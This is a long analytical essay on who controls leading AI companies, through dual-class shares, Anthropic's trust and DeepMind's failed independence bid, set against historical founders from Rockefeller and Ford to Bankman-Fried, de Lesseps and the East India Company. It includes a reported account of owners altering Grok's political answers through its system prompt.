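OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it could not make the dismissal last. At SpaceX, nobody except Musk has even the legal power to dismiss Musk. Other leaders are easier to remove, at least on paper:

| Company | Who chooses the board | Who holds the votes | Who could remove the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
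| SpaceX, including the former xAI | Musk | Musk, about 82% | Only Musk |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, about 60% | The board, which Zuckerberg could then replace |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven directors, and the founders can decide the other three | Seven founders jointly, 50.1% through one special share | The board, if the trust's four directors agree |
| Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin can decide who sits on Alphabet's board | Page and Brin, slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes | Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive |

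### How extra votes work

In most companies every share carries one vote, so anyone who wants a guaranteed majority has to own more than half the shares. Many technology founders avoid this by keeping shares with extra votes.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 20 that carry ten votes each, and the public owns 80 that carry one vote each. The founder has a fifth of the shares but 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. A ten-vote share normally becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it, so if the founder sells ten of his shares, he still has 100 votes and everyone else has 90. If he sells one more, he has 90 votes against 91 and loses his majority.

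The same rule can increase a founder's power even if he does nothing. Facebook, now Meta, gave ten-vote shares to early investors as well as to Zuckerberg. When those investors sold their shares, the extra votes disappeared and his percentage of the total vote grew.

Founders say this control lets them ignore stock market pressure for quick profits. That could help a leader who wants to hold back a dangerous model, but it could equally help one who wants to release a model that shareholders think is unsafe.

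### SpaceX and Meta

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of shares, ordinary Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. In May, Musk had 5.57 billion Class B shares and 849 million Class A shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to prospectus figures in Outlook Business' *Musk's Net Worth Set to Hit $970 Bn on SpaceX IPO*. The sale of new shares to the public in June reduced this to about 82%, by the estimate in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B*.

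Only a vote of the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, so the directors can't dismiss him themselves. In *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026), the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk says this is uncommon. Normally a board can dismiss even a founder who holds most of the votes, and the founder then has to respond by replacing the board. That takes time and forces both sides to explain themselves.

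Other shareholders can hardly put a proposal to a vote. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) notes that a shareholder making a proposal must hold shares worth $1 million, or 3% of the votes, for six months and then solicit shareholders with at least 67% of the voting power. Everyone except Musk has about 18% together, so nobody can meet this condition without soliciting Musk. He can also pass Class B shares to relatives and family trusts without losing the extra votes, so his heirs could inherit control of the company.

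CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and two New York officials objected to half a dozen of these rules before the listing. Fortune (2026) reports that every rule they criticised appeared in the filing anyway. Investors still bought about $75 billion of shares, and because they knew the terms, it is hard to argue that Musk tricked them. But Grok and SpaceX's satellites also affect people who never bought shares and have no vote.

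Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes with around an eighth of its shares. Nasdaq rules let a company go without a majority of independent directors if one person holds most of the votes, as Musk and Zuckerberg do. Meta has kept an independent majority anyway (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain Board Control*). Independent directors can question Zuckerberg and could vote to dismiss him, but they know he can decide whether they keep their seats.

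### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy who have no financial interest in the company. The trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of the seven, but gives it no vote on most other matters.

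Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Unlike Musk's percentage, theirs cannot fall when the company issues more shares, because the Class F share's votes increase in proportion. If ordinary shareholders have 1,000 votes, the Class F share has 1,004; if they have 2,000, it has 2,008.

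Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. When all seven agree, they therefore have about 61%.

Dario Amodei has much less personal control than Musk because each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four founders can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, so four of his colleagues could use the share against him. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* Public shareholders could therefore have some influence when the founders disagree, so the Los Angeles Times slightly overstated the case when it wrote that they would have no voice in how Anthropic is run.

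According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to persuade its four directors to dismiss him, or replace them with people who would. Even then, Amodei could keep his board seat if the founders supported him.

Anthropic announced only in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust outnumbered the others, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. The trust can lose this majority without any rule change if it leaves a seat empty. By early October one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side, and the company's rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), described this arrangement a few weeks before the listing.

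Anthropic's investors, or its founders and employees together, may also be able to overrule the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. loops did not find this power in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed that it was in the trust's governing agreement, which is not public. thezvi found that the October filing lets the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

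In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get the board's decision reversed. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's employees could reverse a board decision with a vote. But the founders would need the employees' support, so employees who trusted the trustees more than Amodei could refuse to help him.

The trust would become more powerful if the founders left. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to choose most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace them all at once. These changes may come too late to matter, since Amodei and his co-founders are likely to stay well beyond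 2027, when he thinks powerful AI could arrive.

The structure makes it easier for Anthropic to put safety before profit. For example, Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion, but they could not vote Amodei out for delaying a model because their shares generally carry no votes. The trust is also a more independent check than anything at SpaceX. But the public cannot read its agreement, and the trustees choose their own successors, so outsiders have little way to tell whether the trustees would ever use their power.

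### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Hassabis has no special shares in Alphabet and no independent board to protect him. Pichai can give his work to someone else, and Page and Brin have enough votes to replace the directors who employ Pichai.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had considered a structure normally used by nonprofits, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the effort was over. Instead, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

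DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because they had already sold the company to Google, which was paying for its research. DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million in its 2019 accounts, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which made separation even harder.

Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk's terms in 2017 for the same reason that DeepMind's founders gave Google, but Brockman and Sutskever could still refuse to sign. Anthropic's founders wrote their special share into the company's rules before selling stock to the public. The contrast suggests that leaders who want limits on a future owner should agree on those limits before they need that owner's money, although OpenAI's later history shows that an early agreement may not last.

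### Money, machines and users

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price in June, when Musk's fortune was close to $970 billion. Anthropic's seven founders together held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at its offer price of $83.

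Most of this wealth is in shares that the owners can't sell quickly. Musk agreed not to sell any for 366 days after SpaceX started trading. A billionaire can still borrow against shares or give them away, and people respond to someone who might make a large investment or donation. But market value is a poor measure of what a leader can make other people do. Amodei's company became worth more than Musk's, yet Amodei has far less control over his company than Musk has over his.

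Power in AI depends more directly on computing capacity, since nobody can train or run a leading model without it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the world's supply, so Pichai and Nadella have machines that Altman and Amodei have to rent. Musk has enough capacity to lease about 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google while building Grok on others.

Zuckerberg has the largest existing audience. More than three billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day, and Meta can offer them its AI without persuading them to install a new app. Altman's ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and Gemini has grown to a similar size. These figures overstate the leaders' influence over any one person, because someone who asks Gemini to shorten an email gives Google little influence over their opinions.

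### Elections and summits

AI companies and their leaders spent heavily before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future, the group that Brockman helped fund, raised about $125 million in 2025, mostly from the Brockmans and Andreessen's investment firm. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own political groups, which focused on state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules for AI.

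The companies were therefore partly paying to defeat one another's candidates. Money also has limits when voters dislike the product. According to Khaleej Times, AI arguably helped Democrats who are sceptical of data centres make large gains in the midterms. The spending may matter more in primaries and state races, where fewer people vote and a few million dollars can make an unknown candidate well known. It can also influence politicians who win without it, if they fear it will go to their next opponent.

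AI company leaders had seats at the June 2026 meeting of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. They could not vote on the governments' decisions, but they could make their case directly to presidents and prime ministers. People who lose their jobs to AI or live beside a data centre rarely get that chance.

### Changing Grok's answers

The best-documented case of an owner changing a model's political answers involves Musk's chatbot Grok. Chatbots receive instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. An engineer can edit the system prompt in minutes and affect every user, while training a new model takes weeks or months.

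In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to questions about baseball. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, but did not name the person. The company started publishing its prompts so that people could check them. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims, but that doesn't establish that he ordered the change.

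Musk's part in a second episode is clearer. That July, Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, which he often worries about. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok. It found that between May and July 11, the answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, while the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, moved to the left.

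Musk could change Grok's behaviour quickly but not precisely. Earlier in July, xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company deleted the posts, removed the instruction and apologised.

People noticed these changes because Grok posts many of its replies publicly and the new ones were strange. A smaller change, such as describing one party's tax plan a little more warmly, would be much harder to notice in private conversations. Researchers can look for such changes by asking the same questions after each update, as the newspaper did, but only if they saved the earlier answers.

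### What holds the leaders back

Although Anthropic is free from its shareholders, it is bound by its commitments to suppliers. By the time of the listing it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It must pay $69.8 billion of that within 12 months, about twice its revenue for the year to September. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it was in no immediate danger, but Amodei needs either much higher sales or investors and lenders who expect them.

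Musk is one of those suppliers. In May, SpaceX's filing listed a contract under which Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. Anthropic also depends on Amazon and Google for sales, since 47% of its 2025 revenue came through their cloud services, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. If either company stopped offering Claude, it would badly hurt Anthropic but also reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic.

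Musk depends on others as well. US federal agencies provided about 20% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*. He also needs Nvidia's chips, as do most of his rivals.

This dependence limits what leaders can do, but it doesn't make them answer to the public. A chip maker that has invested in Anthropic, as Nvidia has, makes more money when Anthropic trains larger models, so it would be more likely to complain about a long pause for safety than about a hasty release.

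Employees whose priorities differ from their leaders' can sometimes change a company's decisions. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its staff protested. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, so a leader has to take a large protest seriously. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and losing a few hundred key people could set it back considerably.

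Departures are a weaker check on a leader when people leave one at a time. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, but Musk's control did not weaken. Staff also lose some of their power to check leaders if AI takes over more of the research. For now, they may be the group best placed to stop a leader quickly, since they are often the first to know what a new model can do and the company needs their cooperation to release it.

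Competition from rivals limits leaders' power in a different way. thezvi writes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when its models had fallen behind in quality and OpenAI's were doing well. Customers can switch models within days, so no leader can charge whatever he likes or offer a bad product for long. But competition also discourages leaders from delaying a release, so it protects bystanders from the effects of a race much less than it protects customers from a single supplier.

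### What Altman and Amodei say about it

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei listed AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. He argued that these companies control data centres, have the most expertise in using the best models, and are in daily contact with huge numbers of people, whose opinions they could manipulate. He wanted the public to examine closely how the companies are governed.

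Amodei also feared that huge fortunes would let their owners buy political influence, and that ordinary people would lose their bargaining power once the economy no longer needed their work. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of the American economy in his day. The same share today would be roughly $600 billion, and Amodei pointed out that Musk was already richer than that. Musk's fortune in June was $970 billion, or about 3% of the economy.

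Altman has warned that no single laboratory should control the most powerful models. That condition would be met if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had such models, even though only a few people would be in charge. His call for democratic decisions about AI goes further, because he would have to accept decisions that go against OpenAI.

Both men had commercial reasons to say these things. Altman's complaint about a single dominant laboratory was useful to OpenAI when Anthropic was ahead, and Amodei's candour supports Anthropic's reputation as the careful company. Their proposals are still worth judging on their merits. Amodei asked for scrutiny of how AI companies are governed, and Anthropic could allow more of it by publishing the agreement that sets out who can overrule its trust.

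## What became of earlier technology founders who promised to serve everyone?

John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune Amodei compared with Musk's, also believed that his business served ordinary people. He once reminded a partner that they were refining oil "for the poor man", who had to have it cheap and good. Other founders have made similar promises since. They can be compared by the good they promised, how they kept control, what they did with it, and what ended or limited it.

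### Oil money and medicine

Rockefeller kept part of his promise. Kerosene for lamps cost about 26 cents a gallon in 1870, when he founded Standard Oil, and about 8 cents in 1885. Crude oil and most other goods also became cheaper in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in kerosene's price was due to him. Meanwhile, Standard Oil got secret discounts from railways, bought out rival refineries and by 1880 refined about 90% of America's oil.

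The courts acted slowly. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust, an arrangement in which nine trustees ran dozens of companies as one. The trust broke up by giving each investor a proportionate share of every company, so the same people still owned the whole business. In 1899 they reassembled it under a New Jersey company. The US Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911) records the argument by Standard Oil's lawyers that these companies, having the same owners, had never really been competitors.

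The Supreme Court disagreed and ordered Standard Oil to dissolve within six months, according to UPI's *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil* (1911), and barred the parts from recombining. Rockefeller received shares in all 34 successor companies just as demand for petrol was soaring, and by 1913 he had roughly a billion dollars, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913*. The break-up reduced his company's power over the oil market but left him richer than ever. It also came late, because new competitors had already cut Standard Oil's share of refining to about 65%.

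John D. Rockefeller's giving resembled what AI company leaders promise. In 1897 his adviser Frederick Gates, a Baptist minister, read a medical textbook and concluded that American medicine lagged badly. Gates persuaded him to found a medical research institute, which opened in 1901 and later became Rockefeller University, home to many Nobel Prize winners. Gates and his colleagues were convinced that disease caused most other ills, including poverty and immorality.

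The results of their campaign against hookworm are harder to measure. Hookworms live in the gut and cause anaemia and exhaustion. Between 1909 and 1914, Rockefeller's commission worked in 11 Southern states and found the worms in about 40% of the people it surveyed. Elman, McGuire and Wittman (2014) describe in *Extending Public Health* how the commission met strong resistance and ran short of time. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the commission's leaders never really meant to eradicate the disease, despite the commission's name, because hookworm returns wherever people stop containing it.

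In 2007 the economist Hoyt Bleakley found that children in the worst-affected areas gained more schooling after the hookworm campaign and earned more as adults. Roodman (2018) repeated the analysis with larger census samples in *The Impacts of Hookworm Eradication in the American South*. School attendance rose faster in those areas, but the trend had begun decades before the campaign, as he explained for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017). The campaign's more certain legacy is the system of county health departments it helped to create, which could then fight other diseases.

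In 1910 Rockefeller asked Congress to charter a foundation that would promote the well-being of mankind. George Wickersham, the attorney general, whose department was fighting Standard Oil in court, called it "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth", according to NonProfit PRO. The Rockefeller Foundation itself has written that people feared private money would tackle public problems without public oversight. According to the foundation's *Beyond Charity*, Rockefeller's advisers made large concessions, amending the plan so that public officials could veto trustees and the foundation would close after 100 years. The bill still failed, and in May 1913 New York State chartered the foundation without those limits, so the critics in Washington who had refused a compromise got a foundation with no outside oversight.

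Critics had reason to worry that the Rockefeller Foundation would serve the family's business interests. In April 1914 the Colorado militia attacked a camp of miners at Ludlow who were striking against a company the Rockefellers controlled. About 20 people died, including 11 children. Later that year the foundation hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a future prime minister of Canada, to study labour relations, and he also advised the family on the strike. A federal commission then questioned whether the foundation was working for the business. John D. Rockefeller never attended a meeting of the foundation's board, because he didn't want to influence it too much, but his son was its first president.

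### Ford's wages and Vail's telephones

Henry Ford promised "a motor car for the great multitude". His Model T cost $850 in 1908 and less than $300 by the mid-1920s. In January 1914 he roughly doubled his workers' pay, to $5 for an eight-hour day. He called this profit sharing, but he also needed workers to stay. They disliked the assembly line so much that the company had hired about 52,000 people in 1913 to fill 14,000 jobs.

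To earn the full $5 a day, workers had to live as Ford thought they should. Investigators from his Sociological Department visited their homes and asked about drinking, savings, lodgers and marriages. A man who failed the inspection lost about half his pay, and he was fired if he didn't change his ways within months.

Ford also used his public aim to justify paying his shareholders less. In 1916 he stopped paying special dividends, saying he would rather lower prices and employ more people, to spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. They were using the money they earned from Ford's cars to build their own, so he also had a selfish reason to stop the dividends. In 1919 Michigan's highest court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million, holding that a business exists mainly to make profits for its shareholders.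 Ford responded by buying out every other shareholder for about $106 million.

After that, no outside investor could object to how Ford used the company. The same freedom that let him cut prices and raise pay also let him do harm. In May 1920 his newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, began a series of 91 articles that accused Jews of a worldwide conspiracy, and Ford's car dealers had to sell subscriptions to it. He apologised and closed the paper in 1927, after a boycott and a libel suit. A strike forced him to recognise a union in 1941. In 1945 his family made him hand the company to his grandson, after his son's widow threatened to sell her shares.

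Theodore Vail, who led the telephone company AT&T from 1907 to 1919, argued for central control under the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". At the time, many American towns had two telephone companies whose customers couldn't call each other, so shops often paid for two telephones. Two separate networks of 50 people each allow 2,450 pairs to talk, while one network of 100 allows 4,950. Vail concluded that competition was wasteful and that AT&T should run the whole system under public regulation.

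Vail's arithmetic supports connecting the networks, but companies can do that without having the same owner. Competition had also spread telephones quickly. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1893 and 1894, the number of telephones in the United States rose from under 300,000 to about six million by 1907, and independent companies ran nearly half of them. As the historian Milton Mueller points out, by "universal service" Vail meant that all telephone users could reach one another, not that every home would have a telephone.

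Vail bought rival companies and took control of Western Union, the main telegraph company. In December 1913, threatened with an antitrust suit, AT&T agreed to sell Western Union, let independent companies use its long-distance lines and stop buying competitors without approval. Congress relaxed the limit on purchases in 1921, and AT&T dominated American telephones until the government broke it up in 1984. By then nearly every home had a telephone, and AT&T's laboratory had invented the transistor. But AT&T had also fought in court to stop customers from clipping to the mouthpiece a plastic cup that kept other people in the room from overhearing.

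### Google, Facebook and FTX

Larry Page and Sergey Brin claimed that their control of Google would protect the public. Their *Founders' IPO Letter*, written for the company's 2004 stock market listing, argued that a well-functioning society needs free and unbiased information, so Google "has a responsibility to the world". It said that shares with ten votes each would help Google meet that responsibility by keeping short-term investors from interfering. Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, would have 37.6% of the votes, and all executives and directors together would have 61.4%.

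The letter also contained the motto "Don't be evil", but it gave nobody outside the company power to enforce it, so the founders' extra votes protected the promise only while they wanted to keep it. One analyst at the time said the share structure was "all about control", according to the Mail & Guardian, and the California pension fund CalPERS had already opposed such shares at other companies. Ten years later, Fortune (2014) found that Google was still the founders' company "both on paper and in the real world". Page defended the arrangement in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* as a way to focus on the long term, and Google later created shares with no votes so that it could issue more stock without weakening the founders' control.

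Google's founders sometimes used this freedom as they had promised. In 2010, after a cyberattack from China, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and gave up most of a huge market. But the founders' letter had also promised unbiased results, and in 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping service above competitors. In August 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. A year later he ordered Google to share some data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

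Zuckerberg told investors in 2012 that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company" and that its mission was to make the world more open and connected. Myanmar shows how that mission could go wrong. Mobile phones became cheap there in 2014, and for many people Facebook was the internet. Army officers used fake accounts to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. By early 2015 researchers had warned the company about violent posts, but it had only two reviewers who could read Burmese. In August 2017 the army began an assault that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

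United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate in Myanmar, and Facebook admitted that it had done too little. The army planned and carried out the attacks on the Rohingya, and hatred of them was much older than Facebook, so nobody can say how many people would have been safe without it. But the company had expanded into a country whose language it could hardly monitor. In a 2016 memo, the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that somebody might die in an attack coordinated on Facebook, and that anything that connected more people was still "de facto good". When the memo leaked, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate, and Mark Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. Outside criticism led the company to hire more Burmese speakers and ban the army chief, but Zuckerberg still holds most of the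 shareholder votes. In November 2025 a judge rejected the US government's attempt to make the company, now called Meta, sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

Sam Bankman-Fried promised to give away the money he made. As a student he took up "earning to give", the effective altruist idea that some people can do the most good by getting rich and donating. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. By 2022 his foundation had promised about $160 million in grants, much of it to reduce risks from AI and pandemics, and FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic. He was also secretly using customers' deposits to cover the debts and investments of his trading firm, Alameda. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted him of fraud, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

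In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would take it, and keep taking it. Each bet raises the expected amount of good by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten bets the expected amount is 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.1%. Someone who reasons this way can think that almost any risk with other people's money is worthwhile. It is less clear that this reasoning explains the fraud. He may have committed it for what he believed was a good cause, but after FTX collapsed he told a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

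| Founder | Public aim | Means of control | What he did with it | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller | Cheap oil, then medical research | A trust, then a holding company | Cut out competitors; funded medicine | New competitors; the 1911 break-up |
| Ford | Cheap cars and good wages | Bought out all other shareholders | Raised pay; policed workers' homes; spread antisemitism | A libel suit, a union and his family |
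| Vail | One telephone system for everyone | Purchases of rivals; long-distance lines | Connected the country; kept competitors out | The 1913 agreement; the 1984 break-up |
| Page and Brin | Free, unbiased information | Shares with ten votes | Left China; favoured Google's own services | Antitrust rulings from 2017 |
| Zuckerberg | A more connected world | Shares with ten votes | Grew faster than Facebook could moderate | Public pressure, in part |
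| Bankman-Fried | Giving his fortune away | Ownership, with no working board | Funded charities; misused deposits | Customers' withdrawals, then prison |

### Founders who gave up control

Some founders have chosen not to own what they built. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 while working at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In February 1993, the University of Minnesota announced fees for some users of Gopher, a competing system that was then more popular, and people began to abandon it. That April, CERN gave up its rights to the web software so that anyone could use it for free, which was good strategy as well as generous.

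Jimmy Wales's internet company, Bomis, paid for Wikipedia when he and Larry Sanger started it in 2001. Volunteers wrote it under a licence that let anybody copy the entire encyclopedia. In 2002, after Sanger mentioned the possibility of advertising, most of the Spanish-language volunteers left with a copy of their articles. The following year Wales transferred Wikipedia to a nonprofit foundation. He kept a seat on its board and some special powers over the website, but gave up most of those powers in 2010, after volunteers protested that he had deleted images without consulting them.

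Berners-Lee and Wales could give up control partly because neither project needed much money. CERN paid Berners-Lee's salary, other institutions ran their own web servers, and small donations eventually covered Wikipedia's costs. They also gave up control early, before investors with billions of dollars at stake could object. And because anyone was free to copy the work, a founder who behaved badly might have lost contributors and users to a copy.

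A company that builds leading AI models has none of these advantages. OpenAI began as a nonprofit too, but its founders decided within two years that they needed billions of dollars. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that others can run and modify the models. This resembles Wikipedia's licence, but users who copy a model still can't afford to train its successor.

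The web also shows that one founder's restraint may achieve little. Berners-Lee's decision left everyone free to build on the web, and Google and Facebook became enormously powerful by doing so.

### De Lesseps and the second canal

Ferdinand de Lesseps controlled his canal companies partly through their investors' faith in him. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use his story in *Power and Progress* (2023) to explain how a persuasive vision can lead people to ignore evidence against it.

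De Lesseps, a retired French diplomat, wanted to link the Mediterranean and the Red Sea with a canal at sea level. He thought trade would benefit everyone and that "men of genius" would solve any technical problem. Egypt's government forced peasants to dig for him, about 60,000 at a time. After he lost most of this labour in 1864, two French engineers designed better dredging machines, which did about three-quarters of the excavation. The canal opened in 1869, and by 1880 its shares were worth more than four times their original price.

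In 1879 de Lesseps proposed another sea-level canal, this time across Panama, which had mountains, heavy rain and a river prone to flooding. He called a congress of experts in Paris but chose many of them himself. They estimated the cost at 1.2 billion francs. A commission that travelled to Panama with him reduced this to 847 million, and on the boat from Panama to the United States he cut it to about 650 million. The commission also estimated that the canal would require digging out 75 million cubic metres of earth. The French removed at least 50 million, and the Americans removed another 259 million after taking over, even though the Americans built locks to avoid digging down to sea level.

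De Lesseps dismissed reports of disease as rumours spread by his enemies. After an earthquake in 1882, he declared there would be no more. By 1886 three experts, two of them from his own company, had separately concluded that a sea-level canal was impossible, but he didn't accept locks until October 1887. The company collapsed just over a year later. About 22,000 people had died, mostly from malaria and yellow fever. According to the National Endowment for the Humanities, he discovered the site's difficulties too late.

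He had some reason for his confidence. Many people had doubted the Suez Canal too, and he had been right to ignore them, so an investor in 1880 could reasonably have expected him to be right again. His mistakes are clearer in the years after digging began, when he kept to his plan despite new evidence about the rock and the deaths. The Americans made some of the same mistakes from 1904, but they replaced their leaders when the work went badly and eventually changed the design.

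Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the French could have avoided most of the deaths with health measures that European armies already used. That may be unfair to de Lesseps, because scientists didn't prove that mosquitoes carry malaria and yellow fever until about 1900. The Americans knew something vital that he could not have known. In *Economists Being Economists*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Sarewitz criticises the whole book for this kind of reasoning. He writes that saying a disaster was not inevitable is a truism and doesn't show that people at the time could realistically have chosen anything else.

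AI company leaders most resemble these earlier founders when an early success leads people to trust them with a different problem. Digging a canal through flat desert was little evidence that a founder could dig one through mountains. Similarly, AlphaFold is good evidence that Hassabis's researchers can solve a well-defined scientific problem with plenty of data, but much weaker evidence that they can control a superintelligence.

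### The East India Company

Several writers have recently compared AI companies with the East India Company, which Queen Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia and which ruled much of India by the early 19th century. In The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), the business writer Gautam Mukunda writes that the company minted coins, levied taxes, ran courts and commanded an army there. It raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. Mukunda thinks that when AI company leaders sit beside presidents at a G7 summit, everyone else's representatives have less power.

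The historian William Dalrymple makes the comparison at greater length in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. He puts the Company's army at 200,000 men in 1803, while Mukunda gives 260,000, perhaps for a later year. Both say it was about twice the size of Britain's own army. Dalrymple's best evidence is that both companies dominated a transport bottleneck. In the 1820s the Company carried about three-quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia, and in 2025 SpaceX launched about three-quarters of everything put into orbit.

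Dalrymple's comparison of Nvidia's value with Germany's economy is less useful, because Nvidia's $5 trillion is what investors would pay for all its future profits, whereas Germany produces about $5 trillion of goods and services every year. He is also too generous about how Britain restrained the East India Company. He opens with the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general in Bengal, in 1788, but the House of Lords acquitted Hastings seven years later. Ordinary laws did more to restrain the Company. Parliament tightened its supervision in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan, and in 1784 it created a board that could overrule the directors on political matters. It ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and on trade with China in 1833.

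The East India Company lost its power in India only after its own Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857. The British government nationalised its territory and army the next year. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* quotes Dalrymple's conclusion that "states can master corporations". That is true, but Indians then spent almost 90 years under a British government they hadn't chosen either. When a state takes over a company, the people the company harmed don't necessarily gain any control.

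Writers also disagree about whether such companies rival the state or work for it. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) reports that the political scientist Allison Stanger takes the first view. She likens the East India Company's gradual takeover of India to the rapid spread through the US government of DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Musk ran, and warns of "unelected digital sovereigns". The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) argues that technology companies are becoming instruments of state power, as the East India Company was. Fair Observer points out that governments gave such trading companies their monopolies by charter and kept a large share of the profits.

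AI companies fit neither description well. They have no charter or territory, and they compete hard with one another. Anthropic has refused some military work, and the government punished it for that. The East India Company never promised to serve everyone, so its history is weak evidence about whether good intentions go wrong. But it shows that a company can govern millions of people while the law in its own country is slow to respond.

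### How much can these cases prove?

Ford and Bankman-Fried are famous partly because their stories are dramatic. If 1,000 founders promised to serve the public and ten of them caused a disaster, a book about those ten would make it look as if such promises always end badly, although the real rate would be 1%. To measure the risk, researchers would have to choose founders before knowing what became of them, and compare them with founders who promised only profit. The six cases above can show how things went wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

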